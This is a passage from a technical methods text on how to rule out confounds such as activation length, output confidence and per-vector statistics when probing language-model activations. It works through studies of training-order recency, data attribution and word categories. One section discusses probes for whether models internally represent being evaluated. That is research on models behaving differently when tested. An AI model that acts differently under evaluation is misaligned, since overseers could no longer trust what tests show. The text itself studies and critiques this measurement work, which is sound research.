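A check on the norm can fail because it combines layers badly. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether a document in a model's prompt had also been in its original training data. For each of nine models, they used 250 Wikipedia passages. Half were from before March 2017, and the models had probably seen them. The other half were from after January 2018, and the researchers treated them as unseen.

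They ran each model with and without the passage and, at each of several layers, subtracted one last-token activation from the other. Their baselines used the norm of this difference, which measures how far the passage moved the activation, not the activation's own length.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUROC over nine models |
|---|---|
| Norm averaged over layers | 0.590 |
| Norm at the best single layer | 0.686 |
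| Norms at all selected layers, as separate inputs | 0.812 |

The gap was larger in some models, such as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, where the three values were 0.537, 0.707 and 0.900. Yu and colleagues' main method replaced each norm with a projection onto one direction per layer and averaged 0.836, so the norms did nearly as well as the projections.

An average can hide the signal. Suppose we measure norms at two layers for two early facts and two late facts. The early facts have norms of 10 and 21 for one, and 14 and 25 for the other. The late facts have norms of 11 and 20 for one, and 15 and 24 for the other.

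| | Layer A | Layer B | Average | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fact 1 | 10 | 21 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Early fact 2 | 14 | 25 | 19.5 | 11 |
| Late fact 1 | 11 | 20 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Late fact 2 | 15 | 24 | 19.5 | 9 |

The averages are the same in both classes, so their AUROC is 0.5. Either layer's norm alone gives 0.75 once the classifier has chosen the right sign. A linear classifier given both norms can separate the classes perfectly by subtracting one from the other.

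Checking the norm at one layer can miss a magnitude confound in a probe that combines several layers, so the baseline for such a probe should include the norm at every layer it uses. A single-layer probe has no direct access to the norms at other layers, but the activation it uses includes the outputs of all earlier layers and may contain some information about their norms.

A strong result from norms does not show that length encodes the property of interest. In Mistral 7B, the profile of norms reached an AUROC of 0.929, but this fell to 0.580 when Yu and colleagues replaced the unseen passages with ones on topics closer to those of the seen passages. The directional method still scored 0.842. Most of the signal in that model's norms therefore seems to have come from topic. The size of this effect is uncertain because another part of the paper puts the drop for norms at only 0.08 to 0.21.

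### Length and reasoning

Length can also be part of what a researcher wants to study. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the norm tracks how intensively a model is reasoning. At layer 34 of Qwen3 8B, they found that the norm was consistently larger when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A probe could therefore distinguish these two kinds of response using length alone.

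They explain the link using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Call the directions $d_i$ and their strengths $z_i$. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert h \rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2.$$

Adding another active direction therefore makes the activation longer. The learned directions are only approximately at right angles, so the relationship is also approximate.

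The same argument may explain why norm-only probes sometimes score slightly above chance. Suppose activations have an average length of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, and the positive class has an extra component of 20 at right angles to the rest. Its average length rises to about $\sqrt{100^2 + 20^2} \approx 102$. If the lengths are roughly normal, a norm-only probe would get about 55% of examples right. A concept with its own direction can therefore change the average length slightly, which may be what happened on TruthfulQA.

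Zhang and colleagues picked out the autoencoder directions that were most active during written reasoning. In four models, the rank correlation between the norm and the strength of these directions was between 0.84 and 0.88. They computed the correlation across all layers, and both quantities rise sharply in the last quarter of the network, so depth could account for much of the correlation. The comparison at layer 34 does not have this problem.

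In the last quarter of the layers, the norm also correlated positively with output entropy, between 0.52 and 0.67, so longer activations went with less confident predictions. The previous section's entropy-neuron example showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which important tokens need a sharper separation between logits, which requires longer activations. That fits poorly with the correlation, because a sharper separation normally lowers entropy.

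They caution that task difficulty and subject matter also affect the norm. If one class contains harder questions, a difference in norm could reflect difficulty rather than the label.

### Cosine similarity and a shared mean

Comparing cosine similarities within and between classes seems a natural way to check direction, but the raw values can be misleading. Suppose the activations share an average vector $\mu$ and scatter around it evenly, with an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$. The cosine similarity of two random activations is then typically about

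$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

When the overall mean $\mu$ is large compared with the differences between vectors, every pair has a cosine similarity near 1. For example, let the early facts be $(10, 1, 1)$ and $(10, 1, -1)$ and the late facts be $(10, -1, 1)$ and $(10, -1, -1)$, with equal numbers of all four. The second coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but the first dominates every cosine. Centring subtracts $\mu = (10, 0, 0)$, which sets the first coordinate to zero.

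| Average cosine similarity | Same class | Different classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Centred activations | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The researcher must subtract the average over both classes together, because subtracting each class's own average would remove the difference between the class means, which is the information a linear probe uses.

A single coordinate can inflate cosines in the same way. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is always −5 and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical cosine similarity is then about 0.27, although the vectors have only that coordinate in common. Centring removes this effect because the coordinate is constant.

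Centring does not help with a large coordinate that varies. If the first coordinate in the table's example is 10 for half of each class and −10 for the other half, the overall average is already zero, so centring leaves the gap at only 0.02. Standardising divides that coordinate by its standard deviation of 10, which raises the gap to 0.67.

### What a cosine gap measures

The gap in cosines has a direct connection to the equal-means theorem. Let $\bar u_1$ and $\bar u_0$ be the class means of the unit-length activations. The average cosine within a class, counting each activation's similarity to itself, is $C_{11} = \lVert \bar u_1 \rVert^2$ or $C_{00} = \lVert \bar u_0 \rVert^2$, and the average between classes is $C_{10} = \bar u_1 \cdot \bar u_0$. Therefore

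$$\lVert \bar u_1 - \bar u_0 \rVert^2 = C_{11} + C_{00} - 2\,C_{10}.$$

The theorem implies that a linear probe trained with a convex loss on unit-length activations can beat a constant predictor only if the right-hand side is positive.

A cosine gap therefore measures the same shift in direction that a unit-length probe uses, but it doesn't compare the size of that shift with the scatter along that direction. This is why a gap of only 0.02 in the table accompanied perfect separation. The same caution applies to the training-order study's cosines for early and late facts, covered in the next section.

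### Evidence for a shared direction in BERT

Klubička and Kelleher's data suggest that BERT's vectors have a shared component, which would make their length easier for a linear probe to read. Klubička and Kelleher note that the vectors' coordinates are not centred on zero. Across their ten datasets, the sentence vectors had norms between 7.2 and 13.3, and the lowest coordinate was −5.43. That coordinate therefore contributed at least 17% of its vector's squared length, compared with 0.13% if all 768 coordinates contributed equally. Very large coordinates do occur, then, but these figures don't show how many sentences have one.

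Sentence length provides another clue. Averaging the vectors of $n$ words, each equal to a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent variation with an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, gives a squared norm of about

$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the shared component $\mu$ is zero, a 20-word sentence has half the norm of a 5-word one, but if $\mu$ is large, the norm barely changes with the number of words. In Klubička and Kelleher's data, the correlation between norm and sentence length was −0.38 for GloVe and −0.10 for BERT. A larger shared component in BERT would produce this difference. Word vectors that vary together within a sentence would also produce it, and they probably do in BERT because it adjusts each word's vector to its context.

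### The leading principal components

Yu and colleagues found that whether the first principal component separates the classes can depend heavily on the model. They joined the activation differences from all the selected layers into one vector and gave a classifier the first one, two, four or eight principal components.

| AUROC by number of components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
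| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| Mean over nine models | 0.621 | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.918 |

For the Qwen model, the two classes would have overlapped in a plot of the first two components, even though four components separated them well. A researcher who looked only at that plot might have concluded that the classes had no coarse difference.

For Mistral, the first component separates the classes almost by itself, which is a reason to look for a coarse cause such as topic. That alone is not enough to dismiss a probe, because the directional method that scored 0.842 on Mistral after the classes were made closer in topic also used first components, computed separately at each layer.

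Yu and colleagues also compared the first component at each layer with the difference between class means. In three models, the class-mean direction did better, with the largest gain in Mistral, from 0.825 to 0.969. Some of this gain may be artificial, because they calculated the class means from 100 labeled passages that were also among the 250 used for evaluation. In thousands of dimensions, the difference between the means of two small groups can separate those same groups by chance. The first component is computed without labels, so its score is not inflated in this way.

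### Random directions

A random direction shows how much of a probe's score any projection would achieve. A researcher can draw one without favouring any part of the space by sampling each coordinate from a standard normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1.

The useful quantity is how far the AUROCs of individual random directions are from 0.5. The average over many directions is uninformative because it tends to 0.5 for any dataset. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and both versions are equally likely.

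Random directions can give AUROCs far from 0.5 when activations share a direction and differ in length. Suppose there are 4,096 dimensions, every activation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a shared direction, and late activations are twice as long as early ones. The rest of each activation varies randomly. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with the shared one, but the rest of the activation also varies little along any one direction, so the AUROC is about 0.82, or 0.18 if the random direction points the other way. If the activations had no shared direction, it would be close to 0.5. Large departures from 0.5 are therefore a sign that something dominates the activations, and length is one candidate.

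In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models represent being tested. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", averaged the differences between the paired activations, and scaled the result to length 1. They used this probe direction to distinguish honesty-benchmark prompts from ordinary user conversations, and the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. They also compared the probe with random directions and concluded that the separation was not a generic property of the activations.

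That comparison cannot rule out a specific confound. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark prompts and the conversations differ in topic, style and length. Their matched pairs make it unlikely that these features dominated the choice of direction, but test prompts can still differ along that direction for other reasons. The probe's score is the raw projection $r\,(u \cdot \hat v)$, where $\hat v$ is the probe direction, so it varies with the activation's length $r$ as well as its direction $u$. Repeating the test on unit-length activations would show whether the activation's length mattered.

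Comparing the probe with random directions was more informative in a second experiment. Another language model rated how clearly each response stated that it was part of a test, and Heidari and colleagues correlated these ratings with the probe's scores. The probe's highest correlation in any model, at any layer, was 0.188. In four of the six models, the best random direction had a higher correlation than the probe. In the other two, the probe's correlations were modestly higher, at 0.188 and 0.159 compared with 0.134 and 0.124 for the random directions.

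This baseline was demanding because it took the best of ten random directions at each layer, while the probe had only one. The probe should still be compared with random directions rather than with zero, because searching dozens of layers for the highest value will turn up some correlation by chance.

### What remains after scaling to length 1

Scaling activations to unit length removes length exactly but keeps any directional information that varies with length. In the previous section's entropy-neuron example, the final activation doubled in length and its direction changed from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.50, 0.87)$. If such a neuron were more active for one class, the norm-only and unit-length probes would both succeed.

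In a transformer, length and direction probably change together in most cases. Layers add vectors to the residual stream, and an addition changes length without changing direction only if the new vector lies along the old one. If a probe trained on activations scaled to unit length matches one trained on the raw activations, the result therefore rules out only the narrow explanation of pure rescaling.

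The norm-only result is often the more useful half of the test. If length has the same distribution in both classes, so does any directional information that depends only on length, and that information cannot explain the probe's success. Most of Aparin and Gaintseva's results are close to this case. When the norm-only probe does well, length could still explain the success of a unit-length probe.

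Vectors scaled to length 1 can also still differ in other measures of magnitude, such as the $L_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Among vectors of ordinary length 1, the $L_1$ norm is smallest when only one coordinate is nonzero, as in $(1, 0)$, and larger when the values are spread evenly, as in $(0.71, 0.71)$. In BERT, the correlation between the $L_1$ norm and the label for swapped words was −0.39 before scaling and −0.44 afterwards.

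Klubička and Kelleher chose random lengths partly because randomising reduced that correlation to −0.10. But the pattern is still recoverable, since dividing each vector by its new length restores the original direction and everything that depends on it.

The per-vector moments have the same problem. Every vector of length 1 satisfies $m^2 + s^2 = 1/d$ by the identity in the first section, so its mean determines its standard deviation. The mean, maximum, skewness and kurtosis can still differ between the classes, so ruling them out as confounds requires controlling each one directly.

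## Matching the two classes on length, moments and output statistics

Balancing the two classes directly controls for per-vector moments and can also control for output confidence. The researcher discards examples until both classes have the same distribution of the chosen statistics, then trains a new probe on the remaining examples. If the original probe depended entirely on those statistics, the new one should score close to chance.

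Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this method in their study of training order. They presented an early version, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, at a workshop in 2025, posted a longer preprint that September and published the paper at ICLR 2026. In the abstracts of both the preprint and the ICLR version, they conclude that differences in activation magnitude, loss or model confidence do not seem to explain the signal. Their claim in the workshop abstract was narrower and covered activation magnitudes and output logit statistics.

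### Facts learned in a known order

The training data are questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when a person was born and what they did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names with three-token aliases, such as *sjdhf*, so that the model could not use facts it had already learned. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group of people for five epochs (complete passes through the data), then on the next group, and so on, for up to six groups.

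The activations come from a question whose wording never occurred in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" Every alias has the same number of tokens, so a given position always holds the same part of the question.

After all six stages, probes trained on the last token at layer 13 of 16 could barely distinguish the first group from the second, with 52% accuracy. Accuracy for the first group against the third, fourth, fifth and sixth was 59%, 71%, 84% and 91%. The means of the six groups also lay along a single direction in the order of training.

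Accidental differences between the groups of people cannot explain this result. Probes scored 50% on a model fine-tuned on all the groups mixed together from the start, and also on the original model before any fine-tuning. But sequential training could make activations longer, or answers more confident, for the groups trained on later, so those explanations need separate checks.

For those checks, they used a model trained in only two stages, with 8,000 people in each. They trained the probe on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%. The workshop version reports 90% accuracy for this two-stage design. The checks do not directly cover the ordering of all six groups.

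### Length at each position

They first compared average norms at layer 13 using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within the classes. A negative value means late activations are longer on average.

| Position | Early norm | Late norm | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (marker after the alias, first part) | 19.23 | 19.27 | −0.164 |
| 10 (marker after the alias, second part) | 24.09 | 23.88 | +0.366 |
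| 11 ("mean") | 10.75 | 10.78 | −0.054 |
| 12 (question mark) | 11.31 | 11.31 | −0.002 |
| 13 ("A") | 12.29 | 12.32 | −0.176 |
| 14 (final colon) | 15.43 | 16.14 | −0.635 |

At position 12, the two classes have the same average vector length and probes still reach about 70%, which is the clearest evidence against length as the explanation. The statistical test behind the table compares only averages, so the spread of lengths could still differ. However, a linear probe that uses length through a shared direction can separate the classes only if their average lengths differ, and here they don't.

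The result shows that a probe can succeed without length at position 12, but a probe may still use length at position 14, where late activations are 4.5% longer. If lengths there are roughly normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a threshold halfway between the two averages would classify about 62% of activations correctly. This is well below 90%, so length alone cannot explain the probe's accuracy.

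Length is not consistently related to training order either. Early activations are longer at position 10 and late ones are longer at position 14.

### Cosine similarities and principal components

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also averaged the cosine similarities within and between the classes. The last column gives the squared distance between the two classes' average directions, using the previous section's formula, $C_{11} + C_{00} - 2C_{10}$.

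| Position | Within early | Within late | Between | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (marker) | 0.9574 | 0.9383 | 0.9475 | 0.0007 |
| 11 ("mean") | 0.8476 | 0.8057 | 0.8252 | 0.0029 |
| 12 (question mark) | 0.9479 | 0.9426 | 0.9451 | 0.0003 |
| 13 ("A") | 0.9827 | 0.9773 | 0.9799 | 0.0002 |
| 14 (final colon) | 0.5158 | 0.4129 | 0.4574 | 0.0139 |

They concluded that the cosines were uninformative because an early and a late activation are usually more similar than two late ones. But that pattern arises whenever the late class is more spread out, and can do so even when the classes are well separated. At the final colon, the classes' average directions are $\sqrt{0.0139} \approx 0.12$ apart. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so if the unit-length activations scattered equally in every direction, their standard deviation along any one direction would be only about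 0.016. Real activations scatter unevenly, but the comparison shows how a probe can be accurate even when the gap in cosines is small.

The high cosines also matter for length because a linear probe can read the norm when the activations share a strong common direction, as they do at most of these positions.

At the final colon, the first principal component explains less than 7% of the variance, the second less than 6%, and the first ten together less than 30%. Early and late facts overlap completely in a plot of the first two components, so the two largest sources of variation do not separate them. Components beyond the second could still do so, as they did for the Qwen model in the study by Yu and colleagues.

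### The balancing procedure

One run of the main experiment controls six activation statistics at once: the norm, the maximum and the four per-vector moments. A separate run does the same for seven logit statistics: entropy, the largest logit, logsumexp and the same four moments. The largest logit and logsumexp also determine max softmax, which is not on the list.

For each statistic, they divide the range of values into $N$ bins, with $N$ between 5 and 75. Each combination of one bin per statistic forms a joint cell, so six statistics give $N^6$ cells. Within each cell, they randomly discard examples from the larger class until both classes have the same number. If a cell contains only one class, they discard all of its examples.

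Suppose there are 100 early and 100 late facts, two statistics and two bins for each.

| Cell | Early | Late | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low kurtosis | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Short, high kurtosis | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Long, low kurtosis | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Long, high kurtosis | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Before balancing, 70 early facts and 30 late facts are short. Afterwards, 30 of the 60 facts in each class are short, and kurtosis is equally balanced.

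Matching within joint cells removes differences that matching each statistic separately would miss. For example, half of the early facts might have short vectors with low kurtosis and half long vectors with high kurtosis, while half of the late facts have short vectors with high kurtosis and half long vectors with low kurtosis. The classes would then match on length and on kurtosis separately, but the two statistics together would identify the class perfectly.

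Balancing also leaves less training data, which lowers accuracy by itself. To measure this effect, researchers train a second probe on a random subset the same size as the balanced set, and a third on all the data. They score all three on the same held-out examples. The difference in accuracy between the full-data and random-subset probes is the effect of having less data. The difference between the random-subset and balanced probes estimates how much the matched statistics contributed to accuracy.

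### Results for activation and output statistics

With all six activation statistics balanced, the probe did about as well at most positions as it did with random downsampling, and far better than chance. Balancing lowered performance more than downsampling did at only two of the last ten positions, or two to three according to the plot's caption.

Balancing the classes on the seven logit statistics lowered the probe's accuracy at the same two positions, and by more than balancing on the activation statistics did. Output confidence, or something correlated with it, therefore contributes to the probe's accuracy there.

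Krasheninnikov and colleagues then balanced the two classes on backward-looking statistics, which summarize the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt. These included the cumulative entropy and the lowest and highest entropy so far. Balancing them had almost no effect at most positions.

To compute forward-looking statistics, they generated 20 continuations of up to ten tokens from each position. They measured the entropy and perplexity over the next three, five and ten tokens, and how varied and how long the continuations were. Balancing these statistics lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained. This was the only group of statistics with a consistent effect.

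### How many examples survive

With 15 bins for each of six statistics, there are $15^6 = 11{,}390{,}625$ cells. The preprint reports 6,400 training entities per class, or 12,800 in total, so there are about 890 cells for every activation. If the activations were spread evenly over the cells, we would expect fewer than four early–late pairs in the whole dataset to share a cell.

Many more remain in practice, because activations cluster and the statistics overlap. The norm nearly duplicates the standard deviation here, so most combinations of the two are impossible. Skewness and kurtosis also tend to vary together when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. That seems to be the case at the final colon, where the histograms extend to about −12 for skewness and 300 for kurtosis.

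Even so, the number of examples falls quickly as the bins get finer.

| Bins per statistic | Joint cells | Kept at the question mark | Kept at the final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,625 | 7,159 | 3,958 |
| 20 | 64 million | 3,012 | 1,469 |
| 35 | 1.8 billion | 634 | 275 |
| 50 | 15.6 billion | 159 | 63 |
| 65 | 75.4 billion | 47 | 14 |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not say whether these counts cover one class or both. The runs may also have started from fewer than 12,800 examples, because no count on the balancing plots exceeds 8,496. This holds even for backward-looking statistics at the alias's first token, where all earlier tokens are identical and balancing should discard almost nothing.

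The finest bins are uninformative on either reading. A probe with 2,048 weights cannot learn much from 14 or even 28 activations, so the balanced and random-subset probes would both do badly whatever the cause of the signal. Their agreement is informative only where the random-subset probe still does well.

The counts also measure how well the statistics predict the class. A classifier given only an activation's cell can guess the majority class in that cell. It then misclassifies every minority-class example, so its number of mistakes equals the number of examples balancing keeps from each class. In the example with four cells, it makes 60 mistakes on 200 facts, so it is 70% accurate.

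We can apply the same calculation to the real data if we assume a starting number of examples. The highest count for activation statistics at any position is 7,792, so the runs started with at least that many. If they started with exactly that many, then with 5 bins the classifier would be about 75% accurate at the final colon and 54% accurate at the question mark. A higher starting number would raise both figures, and both are slightly inflated because the classifier learns each cell's majority from the examples it is scored on. Even so, at the final colon, the six statistics together seem to be a much more serious confound than the norm alone, which gives an estimated accuracy of 62%.

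### Which examples survive

Balancing keeps an activation only if one from the other class falls into the same cell. It therefore favours activations with common combinations of statistics and removes most of the unusual ones. It also favours activations that resemble the other class. At the final colon, for instance, it keeps a larger share of the shorter late activations than of the longer ones.

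Those late facts may be unusual in other ways. If the model produces shorter activations for facts it has learned less well, balancing would select late facts with a weaker trace of recent training. The probe's accuracy would then fall even if it had never used length. A probe that works on the remaining examples may also work less well on the ones that balancing removed.

Random downsampling does not correct for this, because it keeps unusual activations in their original proportions. A stricter comparison would draw as many examples from each cell as the balanced set does, but keep the cell's original ratio of early to late facts. The two training sets would then cover the same combinations of statistics and differ only in whether those combinations predict the class.

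### Differences inside a bin

Coarse bins keep more examples but leave differences within each cell. Suppose the norm is normally distributed in both classes, with equal spread and averages $\delta$ standard deviations apart. If the bins are $w$ standard deviations wide, balancing leaves a gap of about

$$\delta \cdot \frac{w^2}{12}.$$

This holds because, within a narrow bin, late facts are slightly more common towards the long end, which shifts their average by $\delta$ times the variance inside the bin. A variable spread evenly over a width $w$ has a variance of $w^2/12$.

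At the final colon, the plotted range of standard deviations, 0.30 to 0.55, corresponds to norms of about 13.6 to 24.9. The norm's standard deviation within a class is about $0.71 / 0.635 \approx 1.1$. If this range is split into five equal bins, each bin is therefore about two standard deviations wide, and roughly a third of the original gap remains. About 4% remains with 15 bins and about 2% with 20.

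The check can fail even when only a third of the length gap remains. A probe's accuracy depends on where it places its cut, and a small gap can lead to the same cut as a large one. Suppose a probe can use only length. After training on data balanced with 5 bins, it can still place the cut halfway between the original averages. It then gets about 62% right on the unbalanced test set, the same as a probe trained on a random subset. The comparison would show no drop in accuracy from balancing, even though the probe used only length.

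Finer bins leave a smaller difference in norm for a probe to use. With 20 bins at the final colon, this difference is about 0.01 standard deviations, too small for a probe to detect reliably in 1,469 examples. The best evidence therefore comes from moderately fine bins, which leave little difference within each cell but still keep over a thousand examples.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues got similar results when they used bins with equal numbers of examples instead of equal widths. The choice of bins matters most for statistics with extreme values, because a few huge perplexities could stretch the range until nearly all other examples fell into one equal-width bin. This may be why matching on twelve forward-looking statistics, with 65 bins for each, kept 1,930 examples at the final colon, while matching on the six activation statistics kept only 14. Another possible reason is that many prompts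 produced almost identical continuations.

### Scoring on a balanced test set

Balancing changed only the training data, so the shared test set kept its natural differences in length and confidence. Using the same test set makes the three probes easy to compare, but it leaves the loophole above open. Balancing the test set too would narrow that loophole. With 5 bins, the length-only probe would fall from 62% to about 54%, and finer bins would bring it close to 50%.

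A researcher could also test the original probe, trained on all the data, without retraining it, by scoring it on a balanced test set where the statistics no longer predict the class. If its accuracy stayed near 90%, it could not be relying much on those statistics. If its accuracy fell sharply, it probably was relying on them, even if a retrained probe could find another signal.

Testing also requires fewer examples than training. Balancing might leave only a few hundred of 3,200 test entities, but an accuracy near 90% measured on 400 examples would still have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A probe with 2,048 weights trained on 400 examples would be much less reliable.

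Testing the original probe on balanced data shows how much of its success depended on the confound. If a second probe is trained on balanced data, testing it on natural data shows whether it can classify ordinary examples.

### Matching activation and output statistics together

Krasheninnikov and colleagues never balanced the activation and logit statistics in the same run, so in each run the classes could still differ on the statistics that weren't balanced. Suppose a probe uses only length and confidence, which are independent of each other, and the classes differ by 1.8 standard deviations on each. The probe would be about 90% accurate using both. It would still be 82% accurate after perfect balancing on either one, even though length and confidence together account for all of its accuracy.

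In this example, each run would show a drop of eight points. The two groups together are therefore unlikely to be a full explanation at the eight positions where neither run showed a much larger drop than downsampling did. At the two positions where both runs showed a larger drop, the two groups could explain more together than either does alone.

Matching the classes on all thirteen statistics at once with joint cells is difficult, because even 5 bins per statistic would give 1.2 billion cells. Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments and social programmes have the same problem when treated and untreated people differ in many ways, and they have developed two relevant methods.

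### Coarsened exact matching and entropy balancing

Joint-bin balancing closely resembles *coarsened exact matching*, which Iacus, King and Porro (2012) describe in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*. Their method also divides each variable into bins and discards every cell that lacks one of the two groups, but it usually then weights the remaining examples instead of discarding more of them.

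In the four-cell example, every cell contains both classes, so weighting would keep all 200 facts. Early facts would have a weight of 1. Late facts would have weights of 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25 in the four cells, which would make their weighted counts 40, 30, 20 and 10, the same as the early counts. Unequal weights also lose information. By a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 100 late facts would carry about as much information as 45 equally weighted ones.

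The researcher can limit the remaining differences between the classes in advance by setting the bin widths, but cannot control how many examples survive the matching. When the bins are very fine, nearly every cell contains only one class, and weighting does not help with such cells.

*Entropy balancing* avoids cells. In *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, Hainmueller (2012) gives each example in one group a weight so that chosen averages exactly match those of the other group. Among all the weights that achieve this, the method selects the ones closest to the starting weights, usually equal ones. Despite its name, it has no connection to a language model's output entropy. "Entropy" refers to the measure of how far the weights $w_i$ depart from their starting values $q_i$:

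$$\min_w \sum_i w_i \log \frac{w_i}{q_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\, c(x_i) = \bar c, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $x_i$ holds the statistics of example $i$, $c$ selects the quantities to match, and $\bar c$ is their average in the other class. The solution has the form $w_i \propto q_i\, e^{\lambda \cdot c(x_i)}$, so the researcher needs to find only one number $\lambda$ per matched quantity.

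For example, suppose the activations for three early facts have norms of 10, 12 and 14, and the average norm for late facts is 13. Weighting the early activations by 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 respectively raises their average norm from 12 to 13 and keeps all three in the data.

This makes it feasible to control all thirteen statistics jointly. Matching every mean, every mean square and every product of two statistics takes $13 + 13 + 78 = 104$ constraints, compared with more than a billion cells. A few of the constraints would be nearly redundant because the norm and standard deviation overlap, so in practice the researcher would drop one of those two statistics.

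This method gives a weaker guarantee because it matches only the quantities the researcher chooses, so the full distributions may still differ in shape. If the classes barely overlap, a few examples can receive most of the weight, or no valid weights may exist. In the example, no weights on norms of 10, 12 and 14 could produce an average of 15.

### Matched random categories

Another option is to leave the data unchanged and build artificial categories with the same confound as the real ones. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Read Out*, a study of how Pythia language models develop during training. They probed the rows of the unembedding matrix, which holds one weight vector for each token, rather than the activations.

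Their probes predicted whether a word belonged to a category such as animals, using 35 categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Tokens in a category might also be more frequent, shorter or have longer vectors than other tokens. The researchers therefore recorded each token's frequency, length, vector norm, spacing and type, and ran three controls on this metadata:

- a probe given only the metadata
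- probes for random sets of tokens matched to the real category on the metadata
- probes for the real category after shuffling its labels among tokens in the same metadata bin

In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy for real categories, averaged over the two classes, rose from 0.499 at the start of training to 0.874 at the end. The metadata-only probe predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the full probes had higher median accuracy. By step 1,000, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the matched random sets and the shuffled labels.

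Shuffling labels only within bins of similar length reveals a length confound that ordinary shuffling misses. In the first section's example, a norm of 10 separates the classes perfectly, so a probe that uses only length passes the ordinary test. With binned shuffling, each bin contains only one class, so every label stays the same and accuracy stays at 100%. The probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which shows that length can account for its accuracy.

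The same test would work for training order, with the joint cells as bins, and it would use all the data. It would err in a different direction from balancing. If the cells were so fine that each held a single activation, shuffling would change nothing, so the real labels could not beat the shuffled ones even if the signal were genuine. If the cells were coarse, differences within them could still give the real labels an advantage.

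A control on metadata can also miss duplicates. In *Learning to Read Out*, variants such as "dog" and "Dog" could be split between the training and test tokens. Keeping such variants together lowered the final median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. Matching on frequency or norm would not have revealed this small drop.

### Recency, strength of learning and confidence

The remaining signal for training order may still reflect a kind of confidence. Other researchers had found that probes can detect whether a model has learned about something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed the direction from never-seen aliases to those in the first training group, and found that the later groups also lay along it in training order. They suggest that both findings could reflect how models encode "some notion of confidence".

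The direction could track how firmly the model has learned each alias. Older groups would then look old because the model has partly forgotten them. The other experiments fit this idea fairly well. Training one group for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved its class mean further towards the recent end, and retraining the model on an old group moved that group all the way there. Both changes should teach the model the aliases more firmly.

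Another result is hard to explain by recency alone. After the six-stage model trained for 30 more epochs on all groups mixed together, it had seen every group equally recently. Accuracy at distinguishing the first group from the sixth fell from over 90% to about 63%, but the class means stayed in their original order. Lasting differences in how well the model had learned each group could explain this, although the study did not measure them.

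Balancing the logits at each position does not rule out this kind of confidence. At the question mark, the logits predict the next token, which is always "A" in these prompts, so low entropy there mostly means that the model can predict the format. The next token begins an answer about the alias only at the final colon. The forward-looking statistics also cover later tokens, so they include part of the answer even at earlier positions. This may be why only they had a consistent effect.

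Even those statistics measure confidence on a question that was not in the training data. A model could have equally low confidence about the meaning of early and late aliases such as *sjdhf*, but much higher confidence in the birth dates and occupations it learned recently. The preprint does not list the loss on those trained answers among the statistics it balanced, although its abstract includes losses among the explanations that do not seem to account for the signal. A more direct test would be to ask the model the trained questions, record the probability it gives each correct answer, and balance the two classes on that probability.

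## Subtracting output confidence by regression

Regression controls for a confound without discarding any examples. The researcher fits a line that predicts one variable from the confound, subtracts the prediction and works with the remainder, called the residual. For example, a model's *loss* on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that token, so the loss is high when the probability is low. If the loss is 3.1 on a token where the line predicts 2.0 from the model's confidence, the residual is 1.1, which means the model did worse on that token than expected from its confidence.

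### Target, score or activations

A researcher who suspects that a probe detects confidence can subtract confidence in three places. If they subtract it from the target, the probe learns to predict loss that is higher than would be expected from confidence, rather than high loss in general.

Subtracting confidence from the probe's score leaves the probe unchanged and tests whether the rest of the score still predicts the target. Subtracting it from the activations means regressing each of the $d$ coordinates on confidence and giving the probe the residuals. This tests whether a probe can succeed without the part of the activations that confidence linearly predicts.

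Partial correlation is the usual way to apply the idea to a score. It subtracts the control from both the score and the target, then correlates the two residuals. With a single control, it needs only three ordinary correlations. Let $P$ be the probe's score, $L$ the loss and $C$ the model's lack of confidence, such as 1 minus the max softmax, so that all three correlations are positive. Then

$$r_{PL \cdot C} = \frac{r_{PL} - r_{PC}\, r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PC}^2)(1 - r_{LC}^2)}}.$$

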